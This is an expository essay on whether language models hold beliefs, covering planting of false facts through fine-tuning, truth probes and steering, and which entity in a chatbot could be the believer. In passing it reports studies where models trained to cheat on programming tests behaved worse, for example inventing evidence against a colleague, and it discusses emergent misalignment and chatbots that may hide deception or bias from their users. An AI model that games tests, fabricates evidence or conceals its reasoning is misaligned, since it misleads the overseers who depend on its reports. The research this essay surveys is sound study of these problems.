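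The result with the notices resembles the proposed law that people begin to believe claims just by considering them. But the cause may be different, since this training rewards a model for predicting the documents whatever the notice says. A psychofunctionalist would need evidence that people and models take on the claims by similar processes. The result is also a problem for anyone who agrees with Shanahan that a believer must update appropriately on evidence, because the models took on the claims despite notices to reject them. This matters less to a dispositionalist, since people can believe a rumour they first read in an article debunking it.

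### One model for many facts

Training a separate model for every fact is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a single model that would treat any fact in its prompt as something it already knew. They put a fact inside a special tag in the prompt and trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to predict a document that took the fact for granted. They did this for about a thousand facts, with several hundred documents for each. Some of the facts were true, so that the model wouldn't learn that tagged facts are false. They also included ordinary questions without a fact in the tag, to keep the model's other answers the same.

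The researchers tested the model on 25 facts that were not in its training data, and compared it with 25 other models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one of those facts. An answer counted as a success only if it used the fact and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning named the tag or prompt as the source. The original model succeeded on 9 per cent of simple questions about new facts. The success rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

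One of the planted claims was that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old Apple was, the trained Qwen model answered that it remembered Gates founding the company and worked out that Apple was 28 in 2023. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the model did nearly as well as the single-fact models, except on events later than its training data. It more often named the prompt as its source when doing practical tasks.

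People often say where they learned something they believe, so naming a source isn't in itself a sign of disbelief. But a model that writes "the provided facts state" may only be following what it takes to be an instruction. This seems to have been common in the larger Qwen3.6-27B, which acted on the planted facts about 90 per cent of the time, but at most 20 per cent of the time did so without mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger trained the smaller model further, rewarding it for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. They acknowledge that this may only have taught it not to mention its source.

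In another test, after the model had endorsed the fact, a user asked whether it was sure, then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. The original model kept to the fact through both challenges in 0.6 per cent of conversations, the tag-trained model in 47 per cent, and the version with further training in 55 per cent. The single-fact models were more resistant than any of these. Thousands of documents about the fact had changed their weights, whereas the tag-trained model had only one sentence to go on. Many people would also give up something they had read in one sentence if told that every reference book disagreed, so a superficialist should not expect complete resistance.

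Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into the words they make it more likely to produce. They counted how many of the top ten words were terms like "false" or "mistaken". Just after the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for a false fact and 0.007 for a true one. The tag-trained model averaged about 0.01 for both. A single-fact model averaged 0.006 for its own planted fact but 0.32 for facts planted in other models.

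By this measure, the tag-trained model treated a planted fact as it would a true one. But the number of falsity words that came up as it answered did not predict which facts it would keep under push-back (the correlation was 0.03). After the further training, the correlation was −0.37, so the model gave up facts more often when more of these words came up. The tag may also have taught the model to stop marking anything inside it as false. When Sutradhar and Roger tried a separate set of false statements, the trained models still produced some falsity words for statements outside the tag but almost none for those inside it. A deep theorist would need to know whether the model had come to represent each fact as true or had only stopped marking the tag's contents as false.

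Planting a fact can also change unrelated judgements. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. On average, the original model gave a probability of under 1 per cent that they were real, compared with 34 per cent for the single-fact models and 12 per cent for the tag-trained model. Someone who picks up one false belief about Apple doesn't usually become more likely to believe in made-up minerals. By this test, the tag-trained model had changed more like a person who learns something, although the single-fact models defended their facts better.

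### When the measures disagree

Slocum and colleagues taught a model that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. This could be an in-between case of belief or a sign of two separate records, as with the chatbot that got the date of a battle wrong only in a story. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* concludes from work of this kind that language models have "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies" instead of crisp beliefs. A dispositionalist would answer that people's beliefs are also collections of tendencies.

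The opposite happened with some of the subtler false facts, which models defended well but represented differently from true ones. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, then trained a stricter probe to look for any consistent difference between false and true statements. It detected most of the planted falsehoods. When the researchers had planted them with documents, however, it missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

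A superficialist can say that the model believed* the subtler facts anyway. A representationalist may agree, because the representation of a false fact could play the right role without resembling that of a true one. The difference may also come from the documents' style, since they often described the false facts as surprising and the stricter probe relied partly on whether a statement seemed normal. To show that the difference mattered, researchers would have to find that it changed how the model used the fact.

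Other experiments suggest that planted beliefs about what is good or bad may influence behaviour less. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed how positively models spoke about these subjects, but not how they did related tasks. Training on politically slanted conversations did affect later tasks. On a dispositional account, a model that criticises factory farming but ignores it when planning a menu has only some of the dispositions that make up disapproval of it.

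Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a planted belief that passed the behavioural tests but did not have the expected effect on later training. Earlier research had shown that models that learn to cheat on programming tests can start to behave badly in other ways. Telling the model in its prompts during that training that cheating is acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by planting the idea before that training. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described such cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then spoke well of cheating, applied the idea to related questions, and defended it in debate.

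When the model with the planted belief learned to cheat, however, it became worse behaved than models without the belief. Jose and Stastny scored each model on ten measures, including whether it would invent evidence against a colleague. Models with the planted belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55, where higher is worse, and those without it scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had seen the prompt during training behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. So although prompts had planted facts less deeply than documents in Slocum and colleagues' tests, here a prompt prevented the bad behavior that training on 56,000 documents had failed to prevent.

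Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because the model already associated cheating with other bad behaviour. When they planted a new association, between cheating and judging actions by their consequences, learning to cheat did make the model judge actions that way more often. They tested only one model and one set of programming problems, so other models may behave differently.

A superficialist could count the failure as one missing disposition among many. If Cynthia thought that cheating on a practice test was harmless, we wouldn't expect her to start framing her colleagues after doing it. But training changes a model's weights automatically, whether or not the model would agree, so a superficialist might also say that the result has no more to do with belief than a drug's effect on a person does. A representationalist can say that the model had stored the new idea beside the old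 association, and that further training drew on the old one. To test this, researchers would have to look inside the model to see whether the documents had weakened the old association.

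## Measurements of belief inside the model

Researchers can look inside a language model far more easily than inside a person. They can record every activation while the model processes a sentence, change any of them, and run the sentence again. But the activations aren't labeled with what they represent. Most attempts to find beliefs among them begin by looking for differences in how a model processes true and false sentences.

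### How a probe reads truth

To build a probe for truth, researchers run many true and false sentences through a model and record the activations at one layer for the last word of each sentence. They choose the last word because information in these models flows only forwards, so in "The Earth is round", only the activations for "round" can reflect the whole sentence. The probe classifies each sentence as true or false using only these numbers.

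A linear probe does this with one formula:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a single number. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones.

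Real models have thousands of activations for each token, but suppose there were only two and training gave *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. If "Paris is in France" produces the activations (1.5, 0.5), the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and *p* is 0.88. If "Paris is in Spain" produces (0.2, 1.4), the total is −1.5, and *p* is 0.18. Moving the activations in the direction of *w* always raises *p*, so researchers call *w* a truth direction.

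Probes work well for some other properties. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But an Othello square has only three possible states, and anyone can check the result against the board.

### Probes that failed on the word "not"

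In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained truth probes on roughly 6,000 sentences about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Their probes were small neural networks, slightly more complicated than a linear probe. They trained each one on five subjects and tested it on the sixth to see whether it had learned something that applied across subjects, and the probes did well.

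In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for an early Llama model and got similar results. They then noticed that the sentences contained almost no negations, so they wrote some negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the new sentences were true, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the probes were right about scientific facts.

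| Layer | Plain sentences | Negated sentences, after training only on plain ones | Negated sentences, after further training that included negations about companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would have been right about 18 per cent of the time, because it would have got a negated sentence wrong whenever it got the plain one right. The actual scores lie between that and chance. The probes in the last column did little better than chance, even though their training included the plain versions of the test sentences.

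More varied training sentences might solve this problem, but Levinstein and Herrmann think there is a deeper one. Researchers can train a probe only on sentences they can label with confidence, which rules out sentences such as "We are morally responsible for our choices". Nearly all the true sentences that remain are also widely believed, easy to check online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would therefore get about the same score as one that detected truth. The two probes would differ on true claims that most people reject, where a reading of the model's own view would be most useful.

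Even a probe that identifies true statements perfectly may not measure belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them and buys shares according to his own bad predictions. Similarly, a probe might extract accurate information from activations that the model uses differently or not at all.

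### Looking for consistency instead of truth

Labels cause part of the trouble, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. They paired each statement with its opposite, such as "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat". Whatever the facts are, exactly one of the two is true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations that respects this. If *p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) is the probe's output for a statement and *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>) is its output for the opposite, training minimises the average over all pairs of

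(1 − p(x<sup>+</sup>) − p(x<sup>−</sup>))² + min{p(x<sup>+</sup>), p(x<sup>−</sup>)}²

The first term penalises outputs that don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid that penalty by outputting 0.5 for both statements every time, so the second term penalises outputs that don't clearly favour one statement. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total penalty of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.01, while 0.9 and 0.8, which treat both statements as true, give 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13.

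The method often classified over 80 per cent of statements correctly, slightly more than the models did when asked directly. This suggested that a model might represent a statement as false while answering that it was true. On a deep account of belief, the method could therefore help detect when a chatbot states something it doesn't believe.

But when Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences and their negations, the probes achieved a very low penalty and were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. Most had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, whether or not the sentences were true. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide this difference from the probe, but this didn't work here.

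The penalty can't exclude such solutions, because many properties besides truth satisfy it. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is either false or not commonly believed also add up to 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) reached the same conclusion by finding other features in language models that fit the pattern but are not knowledge.

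### Four requirements

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) responds to these failures by proposing four requirements for a representation to count as belief. A representation can meet them to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that the beliefs researchers decode be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the truth. One reason to attribute beliefs to a model is to explain why it performs so well, and false beliefs wouldn't explain that. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to Davidson's interpreter, who starts by assuming that a stranger is right about whether it is raining, but doesn't assume the same about monetary policy. A representation would fail this requirement if its readings for sentences like "Tripoli is a city in Libya" were no more accurate than chance.

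Coherence means the beliefs should be roughly consistent, stay the same when reworded, and extend to sentences built with "and", "or" and "not". Otherwise researchers would be measuring the model's reaction to a sentence instead of its view of the world. If a probe gave very different readings for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", nobody could say what the model believed about the cup. The negation results are an example of a failure of coherence.

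Uniformity means that the same decoding method should work for every subject. Researchers want to use a probe on questions they can't answer themselves, and they can trust it there only if it works beyond the subjects they trained it on. A representation would fail this requirement if it worked for the sizes of numbers but not the locations of cities, or if its direction reversed from one subject to the next. Herrmann and Levinstein mention some evidence of failure from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the truth direction for plain statements about cities could differ from the one for negated statements.

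To meet the requirement of use, the model must rely on the representation when deciding what to write, as a believer relies on beliefs. Accuracy can't establish this, as the example of the uncle shows. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also stresses that probing finds only correlations. To test for use, researchers have to change the representation and see what happens. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that information. If the advice stays the same however hard they push, the representation fails the test.

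Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that all belief requires internal representations. They looked inside models partly because behaviour seemed to offer little evidence of belief, since chatbots can't collect winnings from a bet and at the time did no long-term planning. That reason is weaker now that coding agents plan and correct their own work, and Smolin and Wilder have used bets to predict models' other decisions. But looking inside may still reveal things that behaviour doesn't.

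A deep theorist also needn't accept all four requirements as part of what belief is. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include uniformity because it makes a representation useful to us, and that a model which tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense. If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right that people keep beliefs in separate and sometimes contradictory stores, human beliefs might do badly on both coherence and uniformity. A good result on these tests is therefore stronger evidence that a model has beliefs than a bad result is that it lacks them.

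### Steering along the truth direction

Steering is the usual way to test whether the model uses the direction a probe has found. In the example with two activations, researchers could subtract 0.6 times *w* from the activations for "Paris is in France". This changes them from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 1.1), and the probe's output falls from 0.88 to 0.27. The model then continues its calculation from the altered activations. If it now treats Paris as being somewhere else, the model uses the direction.

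Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four requirements in models of the same general type as those behind chatbots. They applied linear probes to the residual stream and to individual attention heads. The residual stream is the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads are small components within a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

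The larger models did well on accuracy, since they distinguished true from false statements well. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour, which is evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. This is encouraging for uniformity, and it suggests that some earlier probes failed because their training sentences were too similar. Model size may matter too. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *How well do truth probes generalise* reports that truth probes carried over to new kinds of statement better in the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, than in the smaller ones.

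Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it by calibrating the probes, so that their outputs could serve as probabilities, and by using probes across datasets. Moderate coherence doesn't rule out belief, since people's probabilities don't add up perfectly either. But of the four requirements, coherence best separates a view of the world from a reaction to wording, so a moderate result matters more here than it might on the other tests.

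The results were particularly good for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes to propositions on some standard accounts of belief. One of these is minimal functionalism, a version of the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Their conclusion is reasonable for an account that requires little of that role, but strong representationalists require more.

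### Beliefs that survive other beliefs

The probes described so far had to classify every statement as true or false. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad added a third class, "neither". They trained their probe on true statements, false statements and, for the third class, sentences about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" and "Alumil is indicated for the treatment of reticers". A program invented the names by imitating the letter patterns of real ones. When the probe classifies a statement as "neither", they count the model as suspending judgement about it.

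This is an improvement because a model that has no view about a statement shouldn't count as believing or disbelieving it. But people also suspend judgement about familiar things, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A probe trained on invented names may have learned to recognise unfamiliar words. The researchers accept that their sentences cover only one kind of suspended judgement.

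They used the probe to measure how well each belief holds up alongside the model's other commitments. Suppose a model gives the same high probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then less secure than its belief about Paris. For a believed statement *P*, the stability score is

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

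where *x* ranges over everything else that the model believes or suspends judgement about, and Pr(*P* | *x*) is the probability of *P* given *x*. The threshold *t* is the lowest probability of truth among the statements that the probe classes as believed. If there were four such statements, and the probability that Oslo is in Norway stayed above the threshold given three of them but fell below it given "Oslo is in Sweden", the score would be 0.75. To estimate each conditional probability, the researchers wrote a sentence of the form "Given *x*, *P*" and used a second probe to read how true the model represented it as being.

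The 12 models tested were from 2024 and early 2025 and had between 3 billion and 72 billion weights. The typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for what drugs treat. The probability of a statement on its own explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The same statements tended to be unusually fragile in different models.

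The researchers also checked whether the scores were related to behaviour. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then had a user disagree three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence changed more for the less stable beliefs. The differences were small, typically between 1 and 3 percentage points, and only 12 of the 36 results were clear enough to rule out a difference of zero. In one of those 12, confidence changed more for the more stable beliefs.

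Most of the statements in these tests are unrelated. Learning that Surat is in India is no reason to doubt that Oslo is in Norway, so a rational believer would score close to 1. A low score may mostly reflect how easily irrelevant text disturbs the model or the probe. Almost none of the readings obeyed the rules exactly, but making them coherent meant changing each probability by an average of only about 1.5 percentage points for cities and 5 or 6 for drugs and words. A deep theorist can take this as modest evidence that the states the probe reads are related to one another roughly as beliefs should be.

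### Checking the four commitments

Strong representationalism requires more than a good score on these measures. Schwitzgebel invented the imaginary brain-o-scope to mock the idea that someone could look up exactly which belief led Cynthia to go to the fridge. Researchers have something close to such an instrument for language models, so they can check whether a model's workings fit the four commitments.

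Presence requires a representation whose content is what the model believes. A truth direction isn't one, because it marks sentences as true whatever their subject. It resembles the "belief box" more than anything in the box. A probe also can't show whether the model had already stored the content or worked it out while processing the researchers' sentence, as most people would have to do with "112 is not divisible by three". Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations in activations, which exist only while the model is processing text. Cynthia's belief about the beer lasts while she sleeps, and a chatbot's belief that lasted in this way would presumably have to be in its weights.

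Experiments that edit a model's weights are better evidence that it stores facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues located what seemed to be a model's record that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and changed the city to Berlin. The model then wrote that a person walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. If all edits carried over to related answers like this, they would be strong evidence of stored facts. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, however, such edits often changed one answer without changing others that depended on it.

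Probes are also poor evidence for or against discreteness. Their output is usually a number between 0 and 1, but this may reflect the probe's uncertainty instead of a representation that is partly present. Contrast-consistent search, however, penalises outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 more than 0.99 and 0.01, so it pushes its readings towards yes or no even if the model has no firm view. A representation could also be fully present while the model was only 60 per cent confident in it, so a graded truth signal would not refute discreteness. A better test would be to follow one fact through training and see whether the structure that carries it appears all at once or gradually.

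The results are more favourable to kinematics, the claim that beliefs have their effects because of what they are about. Steering shows that something close to a representation of truth affects what a model writes. But in one common test, which Marks and Tegmark used, the model only has to say whether a statement is true or false, so steering might just make the word "False" more likely without changing anything the model would use to plan a journey. The umbrella test is better because the model's advice depends on what the belief is about.

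Keller and Eisenmann report that researchers have traced circuits in language models that carry out multi-step reasoning through intermediate representations. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might first represent Texas and then use that to reach Austin. This is close to one belief causing another because of its content. But Kinematics also says that beliefs act together with desires, and tests with truth probes don't show what functions as a desire.

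Specificity has the least support. It requires that one particular belief caused an answer, rather than another with similar content. A truth direction that works the same way for every sentence can't show which belief did. To test specificity, researchers would have to alter the model's representations of "there is lager in the fridge" and "there is beer in the fridge" separately, and see which change stopped it from sending a thirsty guest to the kitchen. If they couldn't because a single structure carried both, the model would fail the test. Human brains might fail it too, and representationalists would then have to weaken their account or give up the claim that people have beliefs.

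### Knowledge without sentences

A model could therefore have something worth calling knowledge even if it contains no sentence-like representations. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) defends a position of this kind, based on an account by the philosopher Martin Davies. The possibilities range from a program that stores "Paris is the capital of France" in a database and looks it up to a system that merely conforms to a rule, meaning that it gives the answers the rule would give. We can infer very little about how a system works from its conformity to a rule. A network that always tells cats from dogs conforms to a rule about pointed and floppy ears, but it may equally well conform to one about pupil shape.

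Davies's tacit knowledge lies between these extremes. The system has no written rule, but its internal structure makes it behave as the rule describes. This differs from Cynthia's tacit beliefs, which she derives from other beliefs when she needs them. Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge. We must be able to describe the system's inputs and outputs in terms of what they mean. Its internal states must have a structure that its processing responds to. And when several of its responses fit the same rule, they must have a common cause inside the system. If one mechanism leads a model to put the Eiffel Tower in Paris, suggest a hotel nearby and direct a tourist along the Seine, the model may have tacit knowledge of where the tower is. If a separate mechanism produces each answer, the model only conforms to the rule.

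Davies thought that neural networks could not meet these conditions. Budding argues that the networks behind today's language models can, and that preliminary evidence suggests some do. She relies on the Eiffel Tower experiment, in which one change to the weights affected several answers together. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that a model may meet the conditions for some facts and not others. It could then have tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is, but only conform to the rules for more complicated matters such as the outcome of a referendum.

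How much this helps a deep theorist depends on what "tacit" means. Budding distinguishes two senses. In the first, a structure is tacit only because people need special tools to find and interpret it. Such a structure could still be what a representationalist is looking for, just as a sentence in code is still a sentence. In the second, the structure guides the model's behaviour, but it is impossible, even in principle, to say what each part of it means. That would conflict with presence, and probably with specificity. But someone who requires only that belief depend on the right sort of internal cause could still count such a structure as belief, while denying belief to a system with a separate mechanism for every answer.

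### Why a superficialist isn't convinced

For a superficialist, these findings matter only to the extent that they help predict behaviour nobody has observed. Stability scores help a little, since they give some indication of which beliefs a model will waver on when a user disagrees.

The two sides disagree when a probe's reading conflicts with the model's behaviour. Suppose a chatbot says that a drug is safe, recommends it, corrects people who call it dangerous and sticks to this under pressure, but a probe classifies "the drug is safe" as false. A representationalist might suspect the chatbot of deceiving people. A superficialist would say it believes\* the drug is safe, unless the reading led somebody to find situations in which it behaved otherwise. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a chatbot that interviews job applicants and might justify its recommendations with respectable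 reasons while relying on race. Researchers could look for signs of this in the activations, but a superficialist could also test for it by submitting the same application under different names.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal methods are too fragile to settle such questions alone, and that researchers should base their interpretations on what models do. The history of truth probes supports their first point. A test with negated sentences exposed flaws in the early probes, and in the study of stability, one of the simpler probes gave noticeably weaker results than the main one. Internal methods may become less fragile, but even a perfect probe would not change a superficialist's verdict on the drug. For a liberal dispositionalist, a perfect truth probe would also leave open whether the chatbot feels anything.

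In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel writes that he would abandon dispositionalism if cognitive scientists one day identified the specific structure that people have when they believe that their daughter is at school. A truth direction is not such a structure, because it would be the same for a belief about the capital of France.

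## Which entity would hold the belief

On either kind of account, something must hold the belief, either by having the dispositions or by containing the representation and using it. Cynthia is an easy case because one person does the acting, feeling and remembering, but with a chatbot there are several candidates. A probe that classifies "the drug is safe" as false is reading activations from a single conversation. The same weights may be running thousands of other conversations, including some in which users have asked the model to play a pirate or a Roman emperor.

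### Four candidates in one conversation

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the Earth orbits the Sun. The user then asks it to play Aristotle, who thought that the Earth stays still at the centre of the universe, and asks whether the Earth moves. The chatbot replies, as Aristotle, that it certainly doesn't. If we go by what the chatbot says, the entities that might hold the belief differ on whether the Earth orbits the Sun.

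| Candidate | What it is | Does it believe that the Earth orbits the Sun? |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | The fixed numbers behind every conversation | No clear answer, since they produce either reply depending on the prompt |
| The running conversation | The model as it processes this one exchange | At first, but then it seems to change its mind |
| The assistant persona | The helpful character that the chatbot plays by default | Yes |
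| Aristotle | A character that the assistant plays on request | No |

### Whether a role needs a player

Shanahan, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, argued in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we can best understand a chatbot as playing a role. On this view the helpful assistant is a role too. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot says that it has thought of an object. If the user has it generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. A person who had thought of a teapot would say "teapot" each time. The character claims to have an object in mind, but the model may not have settled on one. (A chatbot that reasons in writing before it replies could note down "teapot" and stick to it.)

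A stronger claim is that a chatbot only plays roles, so nothing in it believes anything. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats chatbots as props in a game of make-believe and their words as meaningful only within the fiction. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss a similar view, that the characters a chatbot plays are projections in the user's mind and have no mental states.

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin objects that comparisons with role-play usually presuppose somebody who is playing. Keeling and Street's example is Dungeons and Dragons, where a player has beliefs and desires separate from her character's. The character may believe that a dragon is asleep in the next room, while the player believes that she is sitting at a table with her friends. If a chatbot plays Aristotle in the same sense, something should be playing him, and it should have beliefs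 of its own.

One reply, developed in Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), is that text assembled from human writing needs no player. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, though the photocopier believes nothing about him. Chatbots write new sentences, but so could a simple program that swaps names in old ones. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a language model's sentences can similarly get their meaning from the human sentences it learned from. Aristotle's lines would then be like a recording of a play, which can be heard with no actor present.

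Lederman and Mahowald aren't convinced that this reply covers everything. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who helped to oversee the Reign of Terror and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but that reference can't have come from the training text if nobody there had used the name for him. An intention by GPT-4 to refer to him would easily explain the reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intentions of the developers, the user or the reader could explain it instead, and find problems with each. But GPT-4 may not have picked Robespierre before it started writing, just as a chatbot may not have picked an object at the start of twenty questions. The description might have come to fit him only as the details accumulated.

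Shevlin's objection weakens the comparison with role-play more than it weakens the denial of belief. A sceptic can drop the word "play" and say that the model generates text in a character's voice. Experiments can then help settle whether anything behind that voice keeps its own view of the facts.

### What a role leaves unchanged

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. They tested the model on false statements that its character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They scaled a truth probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

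A prompt made the model claim the character's identity every time but hardly changed what the model represented as true. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character also changed this very little, raising the scores of false statements that the character would have accepted by only 0.05. When a user objected that many experts disagreed, the fine-tuned models defended 14 per cent of these false statements, compared with 65 per cent of true statements that the character would also have accepted. They often took back a claim while still speaking as the character. On both deep and superficial accounts, this is weak evidence that the character believes in the aether. It also suggests that the model keeps its ordinary information about light while playing the role.

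Two other kinds of training had larger effects. Open Character Training teaches a model a character's whole outlook, then has it learn from descriptions of itself written in character. This raised the scores by 0.12, and the models defended 62 per cent of the character's false beliefs. The other kind produces emergent misalignment: training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. This raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56 per cent of the false statements in a wider set. The comparison is rough because the statements differed, but a superficialist would see about the same commitment in both, while a deep theorist has some reason to say that emergent misalignment changed more of what the model believes.

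Long conversations can change the internal readings without any training. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a transcript of a chatbot discussing its own consciousness. Before the conversation, Gemma represented "no" as the factual answer to questions such as whether it has conscious experiences. Afterwards it represented "yes" as the factual answer, though its readings for basic science questions barely changed. In another transcript, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model had much less effect.

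Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as role-play rather than a change in what Gemma believes. If they are right, the direction may reflect what the current speaker would treat as true. A representationalist who used it to find the chatbot's beliefs might instead be reading the character's. It isn't clear why these readings changed so much when Darwin's didn't, because the two studies used different models, subjects and conversation lengths.

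### How philosophers choose among the candidates

Chalmers asks what a chatbot user is talking to. He looks for something that processes the messages, lasts through the conversation, forms a single system, appears to have coherent beliefs and desires, and really has them. The model meets these criteria poorly because it is an abstract object, does not change as a conversation goes on, and behaves very differently in different conversations. A particular piece of hardware meets them no better, because one conversation may move between servers in New York, Texas and California, and one server may handle many conversations at once.

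This leaves the running conversation, which philosophers call a virtual instance. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with Chalmers's comparison to an online shopping cart. Many machines maintain the cart, but it is still a real thing that a shopper can fill and empty. Chalmers himself chooses the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last, because a chat service may switch models partway through. In the Simons Foundation abstract, he ties the entity to the memory of a conversation. Congdon complains that this deals with the mechanics of chatbots and leaves out experience, which would matter to a liberal dispositionalist too.

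Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman start from interpretationism in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They look for the entity whose behavior we can best predict by attributing to it a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. The model as a whole fails this test, so they too choose instances. They predict that an instance will generally try to be helpful, honest and harmless, and will pursue any goals set in its prompt.

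The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) reply that a model also stores results from processing each token and uses them later. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links to earlier tokens. Some of these links carry something like a plan. For example, when Claude was completing a couplet about a carrot whose first line ended in "grab it", it represented "rabbit" before it began the second line.

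A second model that took over in the middle of that line would receive the words but not the plan. It would have to process the transcript from the start, and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that a conversation with two models probably has two minds, whereas Chalmers thinks it has one thread.

They also take personas seriously. Chalmers receives emails from people who believe they have met a conscious being inside a chatbot, a recurring character he calls "Aura". Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which Aura had emerged, then asked it ten times who it was, both with and without altering some of the stored results for the model's own turns. The model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original results and a "language model" with the altered ones. This small experiment suggests that the model keeps up a persona partly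 by using the stored results from its earlier turns.

Beckmann and Butlin end with three candidates for what the believer could be: the virtual instance, the part of an instance in which one persona is active, or the machinery that produces a persona in every conversation where it appears. Each has a drawback. On the second view, a new persona means a new mind, but that mind begins with access to everything its predecessor had learned. On the third, Aura would be one mind across many conversations, and it might believe contradictory things that different users have told it. Beckmann and Butlin don't think a role such as Darwin is a persona in this sense, so Aristotle would probably not qualify as a believer either.

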